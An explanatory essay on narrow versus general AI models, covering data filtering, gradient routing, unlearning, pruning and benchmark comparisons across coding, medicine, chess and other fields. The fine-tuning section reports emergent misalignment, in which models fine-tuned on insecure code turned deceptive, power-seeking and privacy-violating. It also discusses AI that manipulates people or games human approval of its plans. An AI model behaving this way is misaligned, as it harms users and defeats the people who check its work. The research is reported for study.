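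All of this depends on knowing which text teaches which ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two cases where that is unclear. Some unwanted abilities are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computers is to defending them. Others might emerge from data that look harmless, which a filter that searches by subject would miss.

### Putting knowledge in removable parts

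Engineers can control where in the network a model stores what it learns from text on a subject, rather than deleting that text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this. The gradient measures how much a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the model's error. Training normally uses it to adjust every parameter, but in gradient routing the type of example determines which parameters change.

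Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version with these steps:

1. Reserve a small share of each layer for the unwanted subject.
2. When an example clearly belongs to that subject, run the whole network on it but change only the reserved parameters.
3. When an example clearly belongs elsewhere, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
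4. When it is unclear where an example belongs, train on it in the usual way.
5. After training, set all the reserved parameters to zero.

The fourth step gives the method an advantage over filtering, which has to keep or delete each unclear example. Once the reserved part has become good at the subject, further examples of the subject mostly change that part, even if they are unlabelled.

Shilov and colleagues tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The model needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. They then measured how much biology text several models each needed to predict biology as well as an ordinary model.

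| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved parameters, set to zero | 92 million tokens |

The reserved parameters protected as well as the stricter filter, and the model kept more of the neighbouring subjects.

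Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They added four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, alongside a much larger general part that is always on. In their main experiment, training on a virology text always changed the virology modules and changed the general part about half the time. Whoever runs the finished model can switch each subject's modules on or off, which gives 16 combinations from one training run.

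On the researchers' scale, a score of 0.60 on a subject means that the model predicts it as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. With accurate labels, their 800-million-parameter model kept and lost about as much ability as separate filtered models did, and took a fifth as much computation to train. When only half of the data had labels, it scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtered models scored 0.85 because they had learned from the unlabelled half.

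Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to do this with leading models, though each of the two largest sizes had only one run. They measured how well the models predicted text, but not what the models could do with it. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. They say that no method may be able to cleanly separate a wanted ability from an unwanted one if both depend on much the same knowledge.

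### Unlearning after training

Most existing models had neither treatment, so their owners have to modify them after training. Unlearning starts with a trained model and examples of what it should forget and what it should keep. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model further so that its internal activity becomes meaningless on the examples to forget and stays the same on the examples to keep. Another method trains the model to give every possible next word equal probability whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

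The resulting model is as large as before, and at first the targeted knowledge seems to be gone. In Rathi and Radford's tests, a model treated with RMU made much larger errors on medical text than the filtered models. But its errors fell steeply as soon as it was trained on medical text again. The largest RMU model needed about a thirteenth as much medical text to recover as the model trained with medical tokens hidden. O'Brien and colleagues found that a similar treatment wore off quickly even when they trained the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles.

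The fast recovery suggests that unlearning mostly blocks access to an ability without removing it. This may be enough for a business that wants its assistant to stay on topic. But unlearning is poor evidence for thesis (b), because the engineer has hidden an ability rather than chosen to leave it out.

### How pruning works

Pruning makes a model smaller as well as narrower by deleting parts of the trained network. These parts are often neurons, small units that each combine many numbers from the previous layer and pass on one result. Engineers start with a general model and examples of one task, delete the parts that seem unimportant for that task, and usually retrain the rest on the same examples.

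Michaud and colleagues give each neuron a score based on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

score = | average loss with the neuron − average loss without it |

If deleting one neuron raises the average loss on Python programs from 1.30 to 1.31, its score is 0.01, while a neuron whose deletion raises the loss from 1.30 to 1.90 scores 0.60 (these figures are invented). The researchers delete the lowest-scoring neurons first and continue until the network is as small as they want.

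A language model has too many neurons to test one by one, so researchers use the gradient to estimate how much deleting each neuron would change the loss. If a parameter is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.2, setting it to zero should change the loss by about 0.2 × (−0.5), or −0.1. A neuron's score is the sum of these estimates for all its parameters, ignoring the sign of the total. One calculation of the gradient is enough to score the whole network, but the scores can be wrong because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and deleting a neuron is not small.

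They also tried to make networks easier to prune by training them for a while with a penalty called the group lasso. For each neuron, they square its parameters, add the squares and take the square root. They add these results over all neurons to get the penalty *R*, and training then minimises

loss + λ*R*

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with parameters of 3 and 4 contributes √(9 + 16) = 5. If the same two values belong to different neurons, they contribute 3 + 4 = 7. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by concentrating useful parameters in a few neurons and shrinking all the parameters of the others towards zero.

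### Wanted and unwanted skills in the same neurons

The researchers first tested pruning on a network that had learned two combined parity tasks, similar to the one that could not be learned without its easier parts. They tried to keep one task and delete the other. Without retraining, accuracy on the task they wanted to keep fell quickly as they removed neurons. When they trained the network on that task for 1,000 more steps, they could remove many more. A new network could not learn the task in so few steps from those examples alone, so the recovery showed that part of what the original network had learned survived the pruning.

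However, even after the researchers pruned as much as they could without permanently losing the wanted task, they could often recover some accuracy on the unwanted one. Some neurons mattered for both tasks, although the tasks used different bits of the input. The overlap varied between networks that differed only in their random starting values, and some networks did lose the unwanted task completely.

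The group penalty worked much better. After 10,000 steps of training on the wanted task with the penalty, the network could lose more neurons, and its ability to do the unwanted task did not return at any level of pruning. Tangled skills can therefore sometimes be separated, at least in a small network with two artificial tasks.

### Pruning compared with distillation

Distillation leaves the general model intact and uses it as a teacher. A new model, usually smaller, learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. These contain more information than the right answer alone, for example that a badly written 4 looks a little like a 9. Engineers often soften the probabilities to strengthen such hints. A common setting turns 98% and 2% into 87.5% and 12.5%. If the examples cover only one task, the new model isn't directly trained on anything else. But it starts from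 random values, so it has to learn the whole task from scratch.

Michaud and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits. Their general network, which had two layers of 1,200 neurons, recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They wanted a small network for the even digits only, with at least 97% accuracy. For a given number of neurons, pruned networks reached this accuracy with fewer examples than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch. Only heavy pruning reliably reached it with fewer than 25 neurons.

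The team then tried to make a small model for the programming language Python. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python files. For comparison, they trained new models of nine sizes on Python files and distilled others from a larger Llama model. The pruned models again needed much less data to reach the same loss at the same size. Simple pruning followed by retraining seemed more efficient than using the group penalty, which made the language model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python.

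Both experiments gave pruning an advantage by not counting the data used to train the general model. A company can ignore that data only if it already has such a model. Michaud and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, and they did not tune the settings for each size of language model.

Their last result makes it doubtful that they had found a Python part of the network. They deleted parts of the language model at random and retrained it. At first it did worse than a model pruned by score, but the difference soon disappeared. By the time the model pruned by score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model was at 1.301.

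One explanation is that the knowledge needed for Python is spread through the whole network, so almost any large piece contains enough of it for retraining to restore the rest. The scores used to choose what to prune may also have been inaccurate. The researchers pruned both neurons and the channels that carry information between layers. The correlation between the estimated scores and the real effect of deletion was 0.80 for neurons (after taking logarithms) but only 0.05 for channels, so targeted pruning of channels was already close to random.

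The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the digit and Python networks on anything outside their narrow tasks, so it is unclear whether the pruned language model can still discuss Roman history, for example. The experiments show that pruning is a good way to make a small model for one task, but they do not show that the small model has lost its other abilities.

Combining unlearning with distillation may be more reliable. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and others, who made a model unlearn something and then distilled it into a new network. The new network could perform as well as one trained only on harmless data. It learned from the first model's behaviour, without access to the parts of that model where the unlearned knowledge might remain.

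### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Fine-tuning is the cheapest and most common way to make a general model narrower, but it leaves the model about the same size and isn't designed to remove any of its abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes earlier findings that training a model to refuse dangerous requests often adds a "wrapper" around its abilities. The abilities are still there, and more fine-tuning can expose them.

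Fine-tuning can also change much more than the engineers intended. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful or deceptive behaviour on unrelated ones. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and other researchers discovered it by accident after fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. The models also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

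*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control experiment in which the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a computer security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, which showed that the code itself was not the cause. The two sets of examples taught almost the same programming, but only the original set implied an intention to harm the user.

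Other researchers have since produced the effect in models of different families and sizes, and with other kinds of bad example. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things. The paper says the cause is still in dispute, and advises against testing only the fine-tuned model because some of the bad behaviour may have been present before. Its benchmark compares each model with the original and with one that had similar but harmless training.

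One explanation is that a general model has learned the speech and behaviour of many kinds of character from its training text, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens one of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this. It identifies a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity that were common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data and were present before any fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had received no such training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. These rates depend heavily on the choice of test questions, but the two results together are good evidence that the patterns have a causal role in misalignment.

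Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the original model matters. They could use its internal activity on a test question to predict how well aligned the answer would be after narrow fine-tuning. The misalignment was broad, but it affected some questions much more than others. They also varied the course of training, but found no version that learned the narrow task equally well and clearly avoided the broad misalignment.

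These studies are about conduct rather than skill, and a model that becomes malicious does not necessarily get better or worse at chemistry. They still weaken thesis (b) as a claim about fine-tuning, because training a model on narrow examples may change something it uses everywhere.

### A system without knowledge of people

The subjects that researchers have removed most successfully have their own vocabulary, so a classifier can recognise a paragraph about hepatitis or a sentence in Spanish. Understanding people is much harder to remove because it has no distinct vocabulary. A filter for words such as "jealous" or "wants" would not remove "Anna saw who was at the table and put her coat back on", but a model has to take Anna's feelings into account to predict the next sentence well.

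Some AI safety researchers would like to build powerful systems that know little about people. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the case for this in a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human model" to mean a system's internal account of what people prefer, approve of or are likely to do.

One of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons is that such an account makes a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a city, and the plan looks excellent. That is fair evidence of a good plan if the AI has no idea what impresses people. But if the AI knows, the plan may look good because it has learned to produce plans that people approve of. They compare this with a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

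They also worry about programming errors. A system that represents human wishes accurately but pursues them with the wrong sign could do terrible harm. They expect a similar mistake to be less dangerous in a system that solves abstract puzzles. A system that knows about people can also manipulate them more easily, and a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

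A 2020 proposal called STEM AI applies the idea to a whole system. Developers would train a powerful model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools to inspect its internal workings and check that it considered nothing else. Such a system might still be very valuable, for example in protein research or the design of new materials. But it could not help make other AI systems safe for people, because that work requires thinking about people. It might also build other models that do consider the outside world, so restricting its own thinking would not be enough.

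Kumar and Garrabrant admit that models of humans are hard to avoid. A transport network is for people, so even describing the task of designing one reveals something about them. Puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. It is also unclear how to tell a system what we want if it knows nothing about our wishes. Critics add that human supervision also gives a system such knowledge, since a system trained on people's judgements of its reasoning will learn about the judges.

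A model trained on ordinary text could hardly meet these proposals. Kumar and Garrabrant consider an AI trained in a computer-generated world much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human-made text and video. Filtering out every lesson about people would remove most novels, news, letters and history, and probably much of the model's command of language. Even mathematics textbooks include warnings about mistakes readers are likely to make. The persona studies also suggest that models pick up patterns of human character without being deliberately taught them.

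Gradient routing doesn't obviously solve this problem. It works well when the unwanted subject is a small part of the data. The four subjects in the study by Roland and colleagues together made up about 1%. If most texts teach something about people, the reserved part of the model would have to hold a large share of what the model learns, and the model might not be able to read without it. This is a guess, because none of the filtering or routing studies described here tried to remove social understanding.

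Partial success is more plausible. Developers could leave fiction, social media and psychology out of the training data and get a model that knows less about people than today's assistants. But if it could still read and reason, a user could describe someone's situation and ask what that person would do next. The model could use that description just as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues used facts from a passage. A stricter approach needs artificial data like that used to train TRM and Mini-Enedina, each of which does only one kind of thing.

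### Separate circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes a general model general. It may have learned many separate circuits, which are groups of connected parts that each do one kind of calculation, or a single algorithm that it applies to everything. The question resembles the choice between Epoch AI's "contingent" and "deep" readings of the general factor, but it concerns the machinery inside one model rather than the scores of many models.

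If a general model is a collection of circuits, a specialised model could in principle be small and still match the original at its task. Engineers would have to find the right circuits and move them into a smaller network. The pruning results show that this is difficult in practice because circuits for different tasks can share neurons, but better methods might overcome that. If so, engineers could make a pattern recogniser without social understanding by selecting only the circuits it needs.

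If there is one algorithm, a strong specialist has to contain it. Engineers could still remove facts about medicine or Roman history, but the system would remain a general reasoner that could relearn them by reading. Making the specialist much smaller or less general would also weaken it at its own task. Michaud and colleagues say that in this case, building narrow systems as strong as truly general ones "could be a challenge".

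The evidence from filtering and routing fits a mixture of the two. Removing knowledge of one subject does little harm to knowledge of most others, and the model can still read and reason about facts the user supplies. But filtering has mostly targeted knowledge, which should be separable on either view. A more telling experiment would be to prune a model for Python and then test it on logic puzzles that are written in plain words and require no special facts. If it could no longer solve them but still programmed as well as before, the two skills would have to depend on at least partly separate circuits.

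## Specialists and general models tested on the same tasks

A company choosing between a narrow system and a rented general model needs to know which does the job better, or well enough for less money. The answer often depends on how researchers set up the comparison.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose a clinic wants a language model to sort patients' letters by urgency. It can choose between three models, with these invented figures:

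| Model | Parameters | Extra training for this task | Letters sorted correctly | Cost per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 billion | $20,000 | 84% | 0.1 cents |
| Small general model | 1 billion | none | 76% | 0.1 cents |
| Large general model | 1 trillion | none | 93% | 5 cents |

The specialist scores 8 points higher than a general model of the same size. The large general model scores 9 points higher than the specialist, so it is the better choice if the clinic wants the best model available. If the clinic can spend at most one cent per letter, the large model is too expensive and the specialist is the better choice.

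Sorting 100,000 letters costs $5,000 with the large model and $100 with the specialist, and the large model sorts 9,000 more letters correctly. By choosing the large model, the clinic pays about 54 cents extra for each mistake it avoids. That is very cheap if the mistake would delay urgent treatment, but rather expensive if a receptionist would notice it anyway.

Training cost is harder to hold equal. The specialist saves 4.9 cents per letter, so its extra training pays for itself after about 408,000 letters. This estimate ignores the difference in accuracy, the cost of the base model that the specialist started from, and the much larger cost of training the large general model, which its owner spreads over many other uses.

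A comparison between a specialist from 2024 and a general model from 2026 also partly measures two years of progress. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports that most of the medical models it tested did no better than several general ones. It cautions that the models also differed in design, generation and scale of training, so the result does not show that medical fine-tuning fails.

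Researchers should compare a specialist with the general model it came from if they want to isolate the effect of specialisation, and compare the best available systems of each kind if they want to advise a buyer. In programming, these two comparisons gave opposite results.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes both comparisons. The company began with o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, and trained it further on difficult programming problems. The result, o1-ioi, was a specialist for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest with six problems. OpenAI's engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit:

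1. Split each problem into its subtasks and generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write 256 test inputs per subtask, and group together the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Score each group with a learned estimate of quality, and subtract points for failed tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, taking the best-scoring groups first and starting with the hardest subtasks.

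OpenAI measured the effect of each change with simulated contests from Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and about three quarters of the gain came from the selection procedure. OpenAI's next general reasoning model, o3, did not use this procedure and still scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1.

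The olympiad results were similar. Under contest rules, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. When OpenAI raised the limit from 50 submissions per problem to 10,000, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi had often written a good program but failed to select it for submission. o3 later scored 396 on the same problems with the limit of 50.

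o3 had some help of its own. It generated 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. It had also learned in training to write a slow but simple program and use it to check a faster one, which replaced part of the engineers' procedure. OpenAI says the contest took place after o3's training data ended and that a search found none of the problems in those data.

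In this comparison, a newer general model overtook an older specialist within months. That does not show that specialising is useless, because o3 had much more training and OpenAI did not report a contest-tuned version of it. The procedure was still useful. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar method of generating, grouping and ranking programs helped gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, reach gold-medal level on the 2025 problems.

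### Olympiad mathematics

Google DeepMind entered the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialists. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result. A year later, a version of the general model Gemini running in Deep Think mode solved five problems and scored 35, enough for gold.

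The change in working conditions is better evidence of progress than the seven extra points, because the problems differ every year. According to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, experts had to translate the 2024 problems into formal languages for the specialists, which then needed two to three days of computation. Gemini read the official problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit.

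However, Google DeepMind had prepared Gemini for the olympiad by giving it extra training on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, a collection of high-quality solutions, and general hints on how to approach the problems. It was therefore a general model with some specialisation, and we don't know how it would have done without this preparation. The olympiad's graders confirmed that its answers were correct but did not examine the system. AlphaProof also has an advantage that the scores don't reflect, since a computer can verify its proofs and nobody has to trust a grader.

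Geometry programs show how hard it can be to tell which part of a system is responsible for its results. Programs such as AlphaGeometry 2 have a deduction engine, which repeatedly applies the rules of geometry to known facts. The engine often needs an extra point in the diagram to make progress, and a trained network suggests where to put it. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that this combination solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024. The average gold medallist would solve 40.9.

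*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that InternGeometry, an agent based on a language model, solved 44 of 50 geometry problems. It learned from 13,000 geometry examples, about 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry 2. A broadly trained model seems to need far fewer examples in a new field. But InternGeometry also relies on a deduction engine, and most of the problems it failed involve calculations that such engines cannot express.

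The engine can solve most of an easier set of 30 problems even when points are added at random. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a version that works this way and solved 25, about as many as the first AlphaGeometry. With rules of thumb for placing the points, the program solved 28.

### Finance

The best-known specialist language model in finance is BloombergGPT, which the data company Bloomberg presented in March 2023. It had 50 billion parameters and was trained on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. OpenAI released GPT-4, a general-purpose model, the same month. When other researchers compared the two later that year, GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of a set of questions that required calculations from company reports, and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT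 was slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies in financial documents.

GPT-4 was more advanced than BloombergGPT in almost every way, so its better results fall short of proving that general models make financial ones pointless, although people often cite them as proof. Nobody trained a version of GPT-4 on Bloomberg's data, and BloombergGPT would probably have done even worse without those data.

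### Medical questions

Medicine has better tests of specialisation, because several medical models can be compared with a closely matched general model. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes MedGemma, which Google made by further training its small general model Gemma 3 on medical text and images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams.

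| Model | Type | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | small, general | 52.4% |
| MedGemma, 4 billion | small, medical | 64.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | medium, general | 74.9% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion | medium, medical | 86.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | large, general | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | large, general | 93.9% |

MedGemma scores 11 or 12 points higher than a general model of the same size, but the best available general models score higher than both. The larger MedGemma also used extra computation while answering, so some of its advantage may not come from medical training. On MedXpertQA, a harder set of text questions, it scored 25.7%, compared with 15.7% for the general model of the same size and 54.6% for o3.

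*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 61 language models. It ranked them by win rate, roughly the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins. On tasks with a checkable answer, medical training raised the smaller Gemma model's win rate from 32% to 38% and the larger one's from 46% to 50%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a general model, had the highest win rate, at 66%.

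On open-ended tasks such as answering patients' questions, the results were more mixed. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, had a slightly higher win rate than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, though GPT-5.2 came first, well ahead of both. Language models graded the answers, and one of them, GPT-5 mini, is from the same family as GPT-5.2. This may have helped GPT-5.2, since language models can be biased towards their own answers.

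Other tests found smaller benefits from medical training, or none. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models could critically assess research papers, and found a significant difference in only one pair of medical and general models. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well above the best medical model's score. The larger MedGemma scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that had beaten it on MedQA. Training on exam-style questions may improve exam scores more than it improves work on complicated cases.

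### The dispute over OpenEvidence

Many doctors use OpenEvidence, a language-model service that answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature. In June 2026 two studies compared it with leading general models and reached opposite conclusions.

A team at the hospital NYU Langone found that the general models did better than both OpenEvidence and a rival medical service, UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, accused the team of an undisclosed conflict of interest, and said that the general models might have seen the answers to the public test questions in training. The team stands by its study. Reviewers had already raised the problem of public questions, so the team had added 100 real questions from doctors. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing which system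 had produced each one.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence. It suggests several design differences that could explain the disagreement.

| | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
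| Source of the doctors' questions | an institution's ChatGPT service | mostly OpenEvidence |
| Doctors grading | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method | scored each answer separately | chose between two answers |
| Higher ratings | general models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the real questions came from doctors' use of one type of system, and that type performed better. Doctors may send each service the kinds of question it answers well, so a sample of those questions would favour it. Adam Rodman, a doctor who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model.

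Feng and colleagues partly checked this by also using HealthBench, a public set of questions that did not come from OpenEvidence. They scored each system by subtracting the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. For accuracy, OpenEvidence was 24.7 points ahead on its own users' questions and 14.1 points ahead on HealthBench. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin than users did.

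Another weakness is that OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed it. The general models could search the web but received few instructions about what a doctor needs. All the systems got higher accuracy ratings when their answers were longer, and GPT-5.5, which did worst, usually gave the shorter answer. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was in the quality of its sources, which suggests that much of its advantage may come from how it finds and presents evidence. Feng and colleagues conclude that engineering for a particular group of users helps, not that general models are incapable of the work. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

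### Medical images and small models for routine jobs

MedGemma did better than much larger general models on medical images. Sellergren and colleagues compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on seven sets of chest X-rays, tissue samples, skin photographs and photographs of the retina. One of the two MedGemma models had the highest score on six. On the retina photographs, the larger MedGemma was right 75.3% of the time and Gemini 27.7%. Gemini scored higher on skin photographs, with 81.0% against MedGemma's 71.8%.

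Part of the lead comes from MedGemma having trained on other images from the same retina collection, with the same kind of photographs and labels. Two chest X-ray collections not used in its training provide a fairer test. On those, the better MedGemma model led by 11 to 13 points on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed findings and false alarms. The paper appeared in October 2026 but has no results for newer Gemini models, so the gap may have closed since.

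But MedGemma isn't very narrow. When Google adapted the part of the model that processes images, only 2% of the training data were medical, and in the next stage medical images made up 12%. The rest was general material, which helped the model keep its other abilities, and it did only slightly worse than Gemma 3 on general tests. Its results are therefore good evidence that adding medical data helps, but poor evidence that leaving out everything else would. Google could presumably add the same images to the training of its largest models.

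Narrower training also has a drawback. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist medical models performed poorly on rare kinds of medical image, and it describes general models as a viable alternative for those images. In some of its comparisons, the specialist and general models differed in size.

The clearest advantage of small specialists is that they need less computation. The general model that needed the most computation in the comparison used 500 times as much as the smaller MedGemma. Google also trained the small model further to write chest X-ray reports, a routine job. It then scored higher on one standard measure than any earlier system that writes both the findings and the conclusion. Other developers can likewise train the model further for their own tasks. MedGemma's advantage over Gemma 3 was especially large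 when Sellergren and colleagues gave both models only a tenth of the examples available for a new task.

A smaller model can still cost more to use if it reasons at length, because it produces many more tokens per answer. Warner and colleagues found that GLM-4.7, the best downloadable model in their main ranking, cost more per question than the cheapest commercial models. It used about 2,700 tokens per answer, while GPT-5.2 used fewer than 500. The researchers had not tuned the downloadable models for speed, so the true cost difference may be smaller.

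### Chess

Specialists have their largest lead in chess. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.91 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The best humans are rated a little above 2,800. Stockfish, a free chess engine, is rated above 3,500 on computer rating lists, although those ratings are not exactly comparable with human ones.

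General models were far below this level in 2025. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest model, o3 on its low reasoning setting, had a rating of about 758, not far above the average player. The newest general model in the published tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026, played about level with a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200, according to *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026). However, Gemini chose from a list of moves supplied by Stockfish and played only 20 games, so the result does not establish how well it plays alone. Even a rating of 2200 is more than a thousand points below the full engine.

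The type of network used in language models can play chess well when trained for it. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained Llama, a general language model, on chess data, and it reached an estimated rating of 2630, stronger than most grandmasters. The paper also cites an estimate of 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older general model, which is strangely high next to o3's 758. The two figures come from different tests, and how well a model plays can depend heavily on how the test presents the board and asks for moves.

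Fine-tuning also helps when model size stays the same. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on chess and brought its play close to that of much larger reasoning models. All of these models are still far behind Stockfish, which examines millions of positions per second, while a language model has to write out each line of play it examines one token at a time.

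### Weather and image segmentation

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to many national weather services, began running an AI forecasting system daily in February 2025. The system learned from decades of weather records and uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the centre's physics-based model. General language models have not taken over this work. An assistant asked about tomorrow's rain normally looks up a forecast from a specialised system.

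Weather models are becoming broader within their own field. Microsoft trained Aurora (2025) on several kinds of atmospheric data, then fine-tuned it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. Aurora covers more than an ordinary forecasting model but can't process text, so its specialisation, like MedGemma's, is a matter of degree.

Image segmentation means marking exactly which pixels belong to an object, such as a tumour or a bicycle. Meta's SAM 3, from November 2025, does this for every object that matches a short phrase. Some general models can also draw outlines, but in Meta's own tests Gemini 2.5 did far worse than SAM 3. Medical models are also weak at the related task of drawing a box around parts of the body in chest X-rays. Sellergren and colleagues measured how much the models' boxes overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.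 The larger MedGemma, which had been trained on this task, scored 0.16, and Gemma 3 scored 0.08.

### General models that call specialists

In ordinary use, a general model can hand tasks such as chess and weather forecasting to a specialist instead of doing them itself. It can send a chess position to Stockfish, or a phrase and a photograph to SAM 3. The specialist does the difficult part, although the user sees what looks like a single very capable system.

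Test results are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report scores for the general model alone, the tool alone and the two together. The geometry results nearly meet this standard. A deduction engine with random points already solved 25 of 30 problems, so the rules of thumb that raised the total to 28 account for three. In the chess test, a random baseline lost heavily even to Stockfish limited to a rating of 1320, so Gemini's choices must have contributed a great deal, although the engine had found the moves.

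Calling a tool also adds a way to fail. If a general model picks the right tool and gives it the right input 95% of the time, and the tool is right 98% of the time, the pair will be right about 93% of the time (again with invented figures, and assuming that a wrong call always gives a wrong answer). Someone who always needs the same tool is better off using it directly. The general model is more useful when requests vary, or when they are in ordinary language and a person would otherwise have to translate them, as the experts did for AlphaProof.

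Tools can also make specialist training less necessary. When o3 runs a program to check its answer, the tool is an ordinary computer, and the general model supplies the skill of checking. A model that programs well can write a small specialist program when it needs one, such as a solver for a particular kind of timetable. But when general models depend on Stockfish or a weather model, people have a reason to keep and improve those specialists.

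### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on four features that might explain which kind of system performs better. The only general models it includes are those that work without a specialist tool.

| Task | Arrives as text | Cheap automatic score | Needs outside knowledge | Large stock of data outside ordinary text | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | yes | yes | some | no | general |
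| Olympiad mathematics | yes | only for formal proofs | some | no | general |
| Medical exam questions | yes | yes | a lot | no | general |
| Doctors' everyday questions | yes | no | a lot | no | disputed |
| Retina photographs | no | yes, with labelled images | little | yes | specialist, in tests with 2025 models |
| Chess | yes, as written moves | yes | none | yes, from self-play | specialist |
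| Weather forecasting | no | yes, after a few days | little | yes | specialist |

General models learn mainly from text, so whether a task is in text explains much of how they compare with specialists. There are exceptions. General models still lose at chess, although a game is easy to write down as text, and Gemini beat the specialised medical model on skin photographs.

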